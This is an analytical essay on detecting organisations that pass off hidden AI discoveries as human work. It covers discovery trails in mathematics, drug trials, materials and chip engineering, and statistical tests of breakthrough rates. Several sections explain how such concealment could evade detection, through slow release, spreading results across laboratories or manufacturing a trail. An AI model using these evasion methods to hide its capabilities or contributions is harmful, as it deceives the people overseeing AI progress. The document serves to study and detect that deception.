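Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been much harder to pass off as unaided work. Alpöge released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a readable paper. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also cites an account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, so Alpöge did far more than type in a question.

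A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved it, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. The communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude, although Alpöge had credited it the day before. A historian with only their announcement would attribute the proof to Alpöge alone. Rubinstein (2026), who ran a separate check of all 175,187 files, named both in the title *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

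If Alpöge had not mentioned Claude either, the length of the code would still have shown that a machine wrote it. A person writing 1,000 lines every day would need more than 46 years to write 17 million. The length doesn't show that an AI found the proof, since a mathematician who already had one could ask an AI to translate it into Lean. But that mathematician would have a readable proof to publish alongside the code, and Alpöge released none. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. After 265 pages, the draft still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove.

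An organisation that wanted to hide its AI could have waited for a shorter proof before publishing. Rubinstein's page lists a shortened version dated five days after the original.

Even without any credit to Claude, Alpöge's other results and employer would have given an observer good reason to suspect that it was involved. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, Quanta Magazine reports, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University found a proof that the Euler equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Days later Alpöge announced an answer to a well-known question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written using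 Claude. Counting the Riemann hypothesis, these were four major results in four areas of mathematics in about four months. Alpöge also works for the AI company Anthropic, which had named Alpöge as one of two staff mathematicians who examined Claude's earlier result related to the hypothesis.

Most of these clues would disappear if a company gave each result to a different specialist at a different university. The Jacobian counterexample would have been the easiest to disguise because it consists of explicit formulas that anyone can check with algebra software, and these would be the same whether a person or a machine had found them.

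## Checking the trail a discovery leaves in each field

A formula such as the Jacobian counterexample looks the same whoever found it, so an observer has to look at what came before it. A *discovery trail* is the drafts, failed attempts, experiments, purchases, talks and filings that a discovery normally leaves. The discoverers keep some of these records and could withhold or invent them. Preprint servers, trial registries, regulators and suppliers keep others, which are much harder to backdate. A new drug leaves far more records in outside hands than a new theorem does, mainly because people have to make the drug and test it on patients.

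### Mathematics

A mathematician goes from a question to an idea, a proof, a paper and then a check by other specialists. None of this needs apparatus, so AI can shorten every stage. Checking used to be among the slowest. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work the referees were only 99 per cent certain of it, and Hales and a large team finished a computer-checked version in 2014. By contrast, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release.

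An outsider can look for earlier papers on the same problem, a thesis, seminar programmes, recorded talks and the abstracts of grant proposals. Every version of a paper on arXiv also has a date. Typically somebody proves a special case or a weaker bound before the full result.

Some famous human proofs left almost no such trail. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years and told hardly anyone. He released some older research in instalments so that colleagues would not wonder about his silence. Yitang Zhang had published very little before proving in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. An observer who treated a missing trail as proof of false attribution would have wrongly accused them both. Wiles did have a long record in the area of mathematics that his proof used, and such a record is harder to fake than a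 few drafts.

An organisation that already had a proof could also manufacture a trail. Its chosen author could give a talk on a special case in spring, post a partial result in summer and release the full proof in autumn, all with genuine dates. The organisation would risk being beaten to publication during the delay, since somebody using a public AI system might find the same proof.

### From target to trial: rentosertib

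A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it and test it in animals. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dose in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and phase III repeats that test in a much larger group before a regulator decides whether to approve the drug.

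Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine credits its AI with both the drug's target and the molecule. If it had credited its chemists instead, most of the later trail would look the same.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early steps, in which Insilico's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, scientific papers, clinical trials and grant applications. The team had tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. For fibrosis, the team restricted the search to kinases, a large family of enzymes, and favoured new targets that a small molecule could reach. The top-ranked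 kinase, TNIK, had been linked to processes that drive fibrosis, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease.

A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose structure was already public. Chemists then had to make and test them. Some of the first molecules bound tightly to TNIK but hardly dissolved in water, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. Further rounds of design produced rentosertib, then called INS018_055. The work took roughly 18 months from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further development.

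An outsider could have estimated some of these dates without Insilico's help. Ren and colleagues give the number of the international patent application, which shows it was published in 2022. Patent offices normally publish such applications 18 months after the first filing, so Insilico must have filed by the middle of 2021 and had probably made rentosertib or closely related compounds by then.

The human trials left a more detailed public trail:

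- **Phase I.** Ren and colleagues report a registered trial with 78 healthy participants, which supported the drug's safety. A separate trial in China gave comparable results.
- **Phase IIa**, a small early version of phase II. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, published the results. Insilico Medicine (2026) gives the details: 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. On the highest single daily dose, the amount of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3.
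- **Phase III.** Insilico announced this trial in July 2026 and plans to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks of treatment. On 9 September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient.

The phase IIa result is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works, because each group had only about 18 people and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. According to Drug Discovery and Development, the most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped phase IIb, the larger trial that often comes next, and went straight to phase III in China. Even so, more than five years passed between the patent filing and the first phase III patient. Even if all 320 patients had started treatment on the day of the September announcement, they would not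 finish until September 2027.

### Why a better molecule still takes years

The most widely used success rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), which found that 80 to 90 per cent of molecules from companies built around AI succeeded in phase I and about 40 per cent in phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* counts 21 phase I successes among the 24 molecules that had completed the phase by the end of 2023, and puts the historical industry rate at 40 to 65 per cent.

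This advantage may be due to chance, because few trials have been completed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase I and 33 per cent from phase II, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. With 21 successes in 24 phase I trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68 to 97 per cent, which just includes the FDA's 70 per cent. For phase II, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an industry average of 29 per cent but notes that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 74 per cent.

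A later count has the same weakness. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference abstract that found 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials, of which 60 had completed phase I and only 8 phase II. There is no phase III success rate yet. AIAIAI.FYI reported in November 2026 that the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, is due for a decision in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

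*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why success in phase I might not carry over to phase II. Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II also tests whether acting on the drug's target treats the disease, and even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if its target has little to do with the disease. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 met its safety goal in 2023 but did not relieve itching or inflammation. A drug for the nerve disease ALS from another AI company, Verge Genomics, also missed its main efficacy goal, and a blood marker that it should have lowered went up. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a less flattering explanation for the phase I results from Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI projects work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where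 safety problems are less likely anyway.

AI has shortened the early stages of drug development much more than the trials. Insilico says it usually reaches a preclinical candidate in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. Even if a secret AI system designed a flawless molecule in an afternoon, the company would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. A very effective drug could get through trials faster, since a large benefit shows up in a smaller trial and regulators sometimes approve such drugs early. But measuring the effect of a year of treatment on the lungs would still take at least a year.

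Some of the delay is also administrative. An investor interviewed for *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) expected AI to help with statistics and regulatory documents, but not with the harder work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

Because of this delay, the observer sees evidence that a discovery matters long after the discovery itself. Suppose a company used a hidden capability to design twenty excellent drugs in one month. Its patent applications would appear about 18 months later and look much like other companies' applications. Only the phase II results, years after that, would show that the drugs were unusually good. By then, public AI might be able to design them too. The observer therefore has to compare each drug with what public AI could do when the patent was filed, not when the trial results came out.

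Trial registries help with dates, because US law requires companies to register most drug trials beyond phase I, and ICMJE's journals will not normally publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling the first patient. However, the US registry does not record whether AI found the drug. The patent application and any chemistry papers are more useful, because they usually list related molecules that the chemists made and tested. Insilico, which uses AI to design drugs, says that it makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project. An unusually short list might suggest that a person or an AI had worked out in advance what to make, but it could also be short because companies don't have to publish every failure.

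### Materials

Researchers can propose a new crystal by choosing its elements and the arrangement of its atoms, and a computer can estimate whether it would be stable. AI has made such proposals very easy to generate, but somebody still has to make the crystal, confirm its structure, test whether it does anything useful and learn to produce it in quantity.

In November 2023, a team at Google DeepMind published *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which introduced an AI system called GNoME. GNoME had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable compared with those already known, and the team singled out about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. On the same day, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* described the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix powders, heat them and analyse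 the products with X-rays. The researchers reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Chemists soon disputed both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use, and others were minor variations on known compounds. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had made no new materials.

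Their main objection was that the A-Lab's automatic analysis could mistake a known compound for a predicted one with a different arrangement of atoms. A prediction might place two metals in a neat alternating pattern, while in a real sample the same metals are mixed at random, often forming a compound that chemists already know. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, conceded that people could analyse the samples better but defended the experiment as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

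A similar dispute followed in 2025, when Microsoft researchers made one compound designed by their system MatterGen and a critic pointed out that it was already known and included in the training data. Investment has since moved towards synthesis. Periodic Labs, whose founders include one of GNoME's leaders, raised $300 million in 2025 to build laboratories in which AI directs the experiments, and Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. At the start of 2026, the field had far more predicted structures than tested ones.

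An observer could learn very little about hidden capabilities from a list of predicted crystals, since public systems can produce millions. A sample with record-breaking properties would be much more informative, and other laboratories can test it quickly if they have the recipe. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that a compound called LK-99 superconducts at room temperature. Its ingredients were cheap, laboratories around the world tried to make it, and within about a month they had largely refuted the claim. The superconducting wire in Tegmark's story would have passed such a test, but the test would not have shown who or what invented it.

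### Engineering

Computer chips leave an especially long trail of purchases. AI can help engineers design the circuits, simulate them and plan the layout faster. The engineers then send the finished design to a factory, where a wafer of advanced chips goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. If the prototype has a serious fault, they have to correct the design and wait again.

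Most chip designers license their software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. Only a few manufacturers, led by TSMC in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips, and they buy the machines that print the finest patterns from one Dutch company, ASML. A secret project to make such chips would therefore need one of these manufacturers or a new factory, which would be even harder to hide.

The chip's manufacturer sees the design and the order but has promised to keep them confidential. An outsider has to rely on customs data, job advertisements, building permits and suppliers' accounts, which may reveal a new customer but not what it is making. Once the chip is on sale, anyone can buy it, measure its speed and open it. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and identified an advanced processor that neither Huawei nor its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, had announced. Tegmark's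 Omegas avoided such inspection by keeping their best hardware for themselves, so only their suppliers could have noticed it.

Batteries leave a similar trail of materials, test equipment and prototype cells, but they take longer to test. Measuring how much energy a new battery stores can be done in a day. Testing whether it survives 1,000 cycles takes 250 days if each charge and each discharge takes three hours. Testing more cells at once does not shorten this, because each cell still needs 1,000 cycles. AI can shorten the wait by predicting how long a cell will last. Severson and colleagues showed in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019) that a model could estimate a cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles with an average error of about 9 per cent. A car manufacturer would still want the full test before putting a new battery in a million cars.

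### Missing records

A missing record is evidence against the named discoverers only if honest discoverers usually leave one. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under its rivals. Suppose 40 per cent of honest breakthroughs in mathematics have no earlier partial result by the same author, compared with 60 per cent of disguised ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 in favour of false attribution, which should hardly change an observer's mind. If 2 per cent of honest drug projects show no sign that anyone made and tested related molecules, compared with 20 per cent of disguised ones, the ratio is 10.

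Gaps in the record should count as only weak evidence that an AI made a discovery, because they are common in human work too. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold laboratory notebooks, failed compounds, exact manufacturing conditions, supplier contracts and prices. Mathematicians commonly keep drafts private, and some hide an entire project for fear that a rival will finish it first. A drug company may not register a phase I trial, and it normally doesn't disclose a new molecule until its patent application is published.

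Other gaps are harder to explain innocently:

- A mathematician can't say which approaches failed, or has no background in the methods that the proof uses.
- A drug company patents far more finished molecules than its chemists and outside laboratories could have arrived at by ordinary trial and error.
- A materials company sells a product with remarkable properties, but nobody on its staff or among its partners has worked on anything similar.
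- A chip works on the first attempt in several unfamiliar designs, with no sign of earlier prototypes.

Even these gaps can have explanations other than a hidden AI. The company may have bought the idea, copied it or quietly hired the right person. If nobody outside the company can test the result either, fabricated data is a more likely explanation. MIT's disavowal of a student's 2024 paper about AI in materials research illustrates this. An observer should therefore first check whether the drug, material or device works.

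### The four fields compared

The last column below concerns a run of successes by one organisation or a connected group.

| Field | Speed of checking | Physical delay | Records open to outsiders | How much a sudden run would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A day or less for some computer-checked proofs; months or years for others | None | Preprints, talks, theses, earlier papers | Less than before 2026, because AI companies now openly release hundreds of results |
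| Drugs | Years, through clinical trials | A median of 8.3 years in clinical development | Patent applications, trial registries, published results, regulators' decisions | Very much, but only once phase II results arrive |
| Materials | Days to weeks for a sample that is easy to make; years for large-scale use | Synthesis, testing and scaling up | Predicted structures, X-ray data, patents, samples | Hardly at all for predictions; very much for working materials with record properties |
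| Engineering | Days for performance; months or years for durability | About three months to make an advanced chip; 250 days for the battery test above | Products on sale, patents, customs data, building permits | Moderately for gradual improvements; very much for large jumps in unrelated products |

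## Testing whether the rate of breakthroughs is abnormal

Productive laboratories have lucky years, so a run of breakthroughs is suspicious only if luck would rarely produce one that long. To judge this, an observer decides what counts as a breakthrough, chooses whom to watch, estimates the baseline rate, tests whether chance could explain the excess, and corrects for the number of people or laboratories tested. The first two decisions have to come before anyone looks at the results, because someone who has already noticed a striking run can easily pick a definition and a starting date that make it look more striking.

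### What counts as one breakthrough

Depending on the definition, an observer could count anywhere from 3 to 722 breakthroughs in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) sorted through the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. The manuscripts deal with 372 open problems, and OpenAI said that the model had fully solved 63 per cent of these (about 234) and had settled special cases of another 27 per cent. The results include 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

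A list of problems drawn up in advance removes most of this freedom. The list of 500 comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which keeps the ranks in each dated edition fixed. Language models ranked the problems by comparing them in pairs, and ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. The fixed date matters more for counting, because nobody can add a problem to an old edition after hearing that someone has solved it. The observer still needs a rule for partial results, because 243 problems in the edition of 6 October already have solved special cases, while another 238 are simply open.

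Measuring the rate of breakthroughs also requires a date for each one. The date of the first public manuscript, or of the patent filing for a drug, is a better choice than the date a database was updated. Thomas Bloom, for example, runs a website that tracks the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them. Over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026). That averages five or six a month, but it isn't a reliable baseline because people had solved some of these problems years earlier. The tracker *Erdős problems in the AI era* also warns that its dates follow updates to the database.

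It is safer to count every breakthrough first and separate out the openly credited AI results afterwards than to count only discoveries that people made without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a benchmark of open problems, has the opposite task of deciding which ones AI has solved. It requires that AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relies heavily on what the authors say. In one case an author said that drawing a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning would probably be impossible, and Epoch AI did not count the problem as solved by AI. An observer looking for false attribution can't rely on the authors, because their account is in doubt.

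### Whom to watch

A count can cover a person, a laboratory or a whole field. Counts for individuals are the most sensitive, because most researchers never have a breakthrough and even two in a year would stand out. They are also the easiest to defeat, since an organisation can release each result under a different person's name. A count for a laboratory would reveal this if those people work together, but not if they work at different universities. A count for the whole field would include even the scattered customers of a paper mill like the one Dolores-Cuenca imagined, but a few disguised results would go unnoticed among everyone else's.

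### The Poisson test

Suppose a laboratory averages 2 breakthroughs a year and then has 7. The excess is 5. The usual way to find out how often luck would do this is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If the baseline rate is *b* a year, the probability of exactly *k* breakthroughs in a year is

P(*k*) = e^(−*b*) × *b*^*k* / *k*!

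where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. For *b* = 2, the laboratory has no breakthroughs in about 14 per cent of years, one in 27 per cent and two in another 27 per cent. The probabilities for 0 to 6 add up to 0.9955, which leaves 0.0045 for 7 or more. Luck alone would produce such a year about once in 220 years. (The test uses "7 or more" because a count of 8 or 9 would have been at least as suspicious.)

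This calculation treats the baseline as known, but the observer has to estimate it, usually from a short record. If the average of 2 a year comes from ten breakthroughs in five years, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 3.7 a year. If the true rate is 3, the probability of 7 or more breakthroughs in a year is 0.034, over seven times the earlier figure. The estimate should also leave out the suspicious year, because including its 7 breakthroughs would raise the baseline and hide part of the excess.

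A small probability means that luck would rarely produce such a count at the assumed rate. It is not the probability that the laboratory is innocent. A real excess could come from a secret AI system, a new method, a large grant or fraud.

### Allowing for the number of laboratories

If 500 laboratories each average 2 breakthroughs a year, about two of them will have 7 or more in a typical year by chance, since the probability for each laboratory is about 0.0045 and 500 × 0.0045 ≈ 2.3. A newspaper that reported on the most productive laboratory in the country would find one that looked suspicious almost every year.

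The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm a year below 5 per cent, the threshold for each of the 500 laboratories must be 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001. The probability of 9 or more breakthroughs is 0.00024, which is above this threshold, while the probability of 10 or more is 0.00005, which is below it. The observer should therefore raise the required number of breakthroughs from 7 to 10.

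The same correction applies to the observer's choices about the data. Someone who tries ten combinations of definition and starting date on each of the 500 laboratories is running 5,000 tests, which raises the threshold to 11. This is the practical reason for fixing the definition first.

A high threshold misses real cases. If a hidden capability raised a laboratory's average from 2 to 7, it would have 7 or more breakthroughs in 55 per cent of years but 10 or more in only 17 per cent. An observer can catch more of these cases by treating a count of 7 or more as a reason to keep watching. The following year, the observer has only two or so laboratories to test and can use a much lower threshold. An innocent laboratory has a 0.017 probability of reaching 6 or more in the second year, so the two stages together give about 0.04 false alarms for each starting year. They catch the laboratory with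 the hidden capability 38 per cent of the time. The second test must exclude the first year's results, because those are the reason for running it.

For individuals, the counts are smaller and there are more people to compare. If 10,000 mathematicians each average one breakthrough in twenty years, about twelve of them will have two or more in a given year by chance. After correcting for the number of mathematicians compared, the threshold is four. Levent Alpöge reached four in about four months of 2026, so this test would have flagged the one mathematician known to have had both an AI company's unreleased models and a run of famous results. It would not have shown which results needed an unreleased model. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used Codex, a commercial OpenAI product, for much of their work on fluids.

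### Why discoveries cluster

The Poisson model assumes that one breakthrough doesn't make another more likely, but in research it often does. A mathematician who invents a technique tries it on other problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in the plane and had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

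The October manuscripts cluster in the same way. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results from the release. Four manuscripts cite a fifth, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Manuscripts on very different subjects can also share a method. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory.

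An observer can check for clustering by comparing the variance of past counts with their mean. In a Poisson distribution the two are equal. Suppose a laboratory had 1, 5, 0, 1, 4 and 1 breakthroughs in six successive years. The mean is 2, but the variance is 4, so good and bad years are more common than the model allows. (With only six years the variance is itself very uncertain, and it makes sense to use the records of many similar laboratories.)

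The negative binomial distribution, a standard alternative, allows for the extra variance. With a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, the probability of 7 or more is 0.035 instead of 0.0045. Among 500 laboratories, that would mean about 18 false alarms a year instead of two. The corrected threshold of 10 would still produce about three, so the observer would have to raise it to 17. A laboratory with an average of 7 would almost never reach 17.

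Another option is to count each technique once, however many problems it solves. This makes the Poisson model more accurate, but an expert has to judge which results share a technique, and should do so without knowing which laboratory is under suspicion. It could also hide a secret AI that found one powerful method and used it on many problems, because all those results would count as one.

### What the record of mathematics gives as a baseline

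There are several estimates of how often people solve famous problems. In 2010 New Scientist published one by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland, who used the waiting times for 18 solved problems to give even odds that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Readers objected that the sample left out problems that were still open, which makes the typical wait look too short.

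Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, redid the estimate using both solved and open conjectures. They found usable dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia's list, 60 of them solved. The data fitted a constant chance of about 1 per cent a year that any given conjecture is solved, or an average wait of 100 years. At that rate, the 84 open conjectures should have produced a little under one solution a year. They put the chance of P versus NP being solved by 2024 at 41 per cent, and the problem was still open at the end of that year.

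Hisano and Sornette had limited confidence in their own figure. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in line with the world's population, so most of the conjectures on the list are recent and people have had little time to solve them. The list also seemed to omit many conjectures that people had solved within a few decades, since a problem usually becomes famous by staying unsolved for a long time. With so few data points, three other distributions fitted about as well as the constant rate.

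In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports a similar exercise by the research project AI Impacts, using Wikipedia conjectures collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. The project used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that here treats an unsolved conjecture as having survived for as long as it has been open. This gave a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6 per cent chance of being solved each year. Bergal lists some of the same biases, and suspects that people forget old conjectures more readily if nobody solves them.

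The most recent count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four.

These sources agree surprisingly well about the period before AI. For 100 famous problems, Hisano and Sornette's rate gives one solution a year and AI Impacts' rate gives 0.6. In djbinder's count there were at most 31 solutions in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. The record year also fits the Poisson model fairly well. At 0.9 a year, the chance of four or more solutions in at least one of 34 years is a little over one in three.

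Under any of these baselines, the expected number of solutions in six months was at most 0.5. The actual number was 32, which is at least 64 times as high, and no correction for clustering or multiple tests could explain the difference. The test works when the excess is this large, but this excess came from AI systems whose owners announced what they had done.

### A baseline that includes public AI

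The baseline rate is the number of breakthroughs to expect if no hidden capability is contributing. It therefore includes breakthroughs that people can make with publicly available AI or by building on published AI results. Until recently, these added little to the baseline in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recalls that the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models of January 2026 at about the level of a contest problem. That judgement was out of date by May. By September, Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* could list substantial AI contributions to dozens of Erdős problems within a year, along with progress on ten other hard, long-standing problems.

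The October release added hundreds more at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 per cent, and only about a fifth of these were counterexamples. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at about three hours of thinking by the paid version of ChatGPT, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000.

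A mathematics department with a few good users of AI could solve more than the old baseline of one famous problem a year without a hidden capability, so an observer who used that baseline might suspect every such department by 2027. Researchers can use public models, and some won't mention it. They can also apply techniques from published AI proofs by hand, as happened after the unit distance result. OpenAI's October model was not public, but its proofs were, and anyone could build on them.

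The observer can correct for this by comparing the laboratory with similar ones in the same year, since they can use the same public models and read the same papers. The comparison covers only results released under human names, so the observer first removes those that openly credit AI. Suppose similar laboratories went from 2 breakthroughs a year in 2023 to 6 after better public models came out. A laboratory with 7 would then be ordinary, because the chance of 7 or more at a baseline of 6 is 39 per cent. At the 2023 baseline of 2, the chance would have been one in 220.

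This method requires comparison laboratories that are not themselves publishing AI discoveries under human names. If an organisation fed disguised results to half the laboratories in a field, it would raise the average against which the observer judges each of them.

A rising baseline also makes small excesses harder to see. When people solved one famous problem a year, two more solutions would have tripled the count. At the pace of late 2026, about 64 a year, chance alone shifts the count by about 8 in either direction, so nobody would notice two more. Removing the results openly credited to AI helps only to the extent that other users of AI also disclose its role.

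The new pace won't last either. Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians and AI systems are using up a non-renewable supply of good open problems. Anyone can invent endless new problems, such as computing a very distant digit of pi, but most of them teach nobody anything. Tao compares this to a region running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. If 32 problems on a list of 100 have been solved, solutions can't continue at 64 a year for long, and the remaining 68 problems are probably harder on average, since AI has presumably tried many of them. An observer should therefore express the baseline as a rate per problem still open and re-estimate it every few months. When few good problems remain, a solution released under a human name would deserve more attention than a dozen earlier ones if the best public models had repeatedly failed to solve that problem.

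### Slow release

Simple arithmetic shows how well slow release defeats this test. Suppose a laboratory's baseline is *b* breakthroughs a year and it adds *d* disguised ones. After *T* years the expected excess is *dT*. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures how far luck usually moves it, is the square root of the expected number, here √(*bT*). The excess reaches two standard deviations when

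*dT* = 2√(*bT*), which gives *T* = 4*b*/*d*².

For *b* = 2 and *d* = 2, this takes two years. For *d* = 0.5, or one disguised breakthrough every other year, it takes 32 years. If the organisation halves its rate of release, it takes twice as long to release the same number of breakthroughs, but the observer has to wait four times as long.

These figures overstate how easily an observer could detect an abnormal rate. Luck alone puts a laboratory over the two-standard-deviation threshold about 2 per cent of the time, so among 500 laboratories there would be about eleven false alarms. The corrected threshold of 0.0001 lengthens the wait at *d* = 0.5 to about 110 years. Even then the laboratory has only about an even chance of exceeding the threshold, because the formula uses the expected excess, and the actual excess will be smaller about half the time. The test also needs a stable baseline,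 and no baseline in science has stayed constant for even 32 years.

Combining counts from several laboratories recovers some of the lost power. If 16 laboratories each have a baseline of 2 breakthroughs a year and each also release one disguised breakthrough every other year, their combined excess is 16 times one laboratory's, but the standard deviation is only 4 times as large. The wait to detect the excess falls from 32 years to 2. Over those 2 years, the observer would expect 64 breakthroughs from the baseline and see about 80.

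The gain from pooling depends on choosing the right laboratories. If only 4 of the 16 are releasing disguised results, the wait goes back up to 32 years, the same as for watching one such laboratory alone. In general, pooling *k* laboratories helps only if more than √*k* of them are involved. The observer needs an independent reason to group them, such as a shared funder, parent company or supplier of computing power, and has to choose the groups before seeing the counts. Trying every grouping would require so many tests that no result could remain significant after correcting for them.

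Pooling also makes an error in the baseline more dangerous. If better public models have raised the true rate at all 16 laboratories from 2 to 2.5 breakthroughs a year and the observer has missed the change, the laboratories would be expected to produce 80 breakthroughs in two years without any hidden capability, the same number as in the guilty case. Pooling averages out luck but not an error shared by every laboratory, so a pooled count needs comparison laboratories from the same years.

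An organisation could stay as close to the baseline rate as it liked, because the supply of results would not limit it much. In OpenAI's release, about 234 of 4,000 attempts produced full solutions. At that rate, a system of similar strength would need to try about 34 problems to get two breakthroughs for the year.

### The cost of waiting

An organisation that holds results back risks having other people publish them first. Suppose it has 12 disguised breakthroughs ready, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody else publishes any given one of them. If it releases one a month, it can expect to be first with about nine. If it releases one every six months, it can expect to be first with fewer than four. In a laboratory that normally makes two breakthroughs a year, the monthly schedule would stand out within a year. The six-monthly schedule adds two breakthroughs a year and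 would take about two years to reach two standard deviations above the baseline, but other people would publish more than half of the organisation's discoveries first.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the real risk depends on how fast public AI improves. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At this pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. If a secret system could handle tasks 100 times as long as public models can, but did not improve, it would lose its whole advantage in two years. An organisation that released one disguised result every two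 years would therefore get only one breakthrough from that lead.

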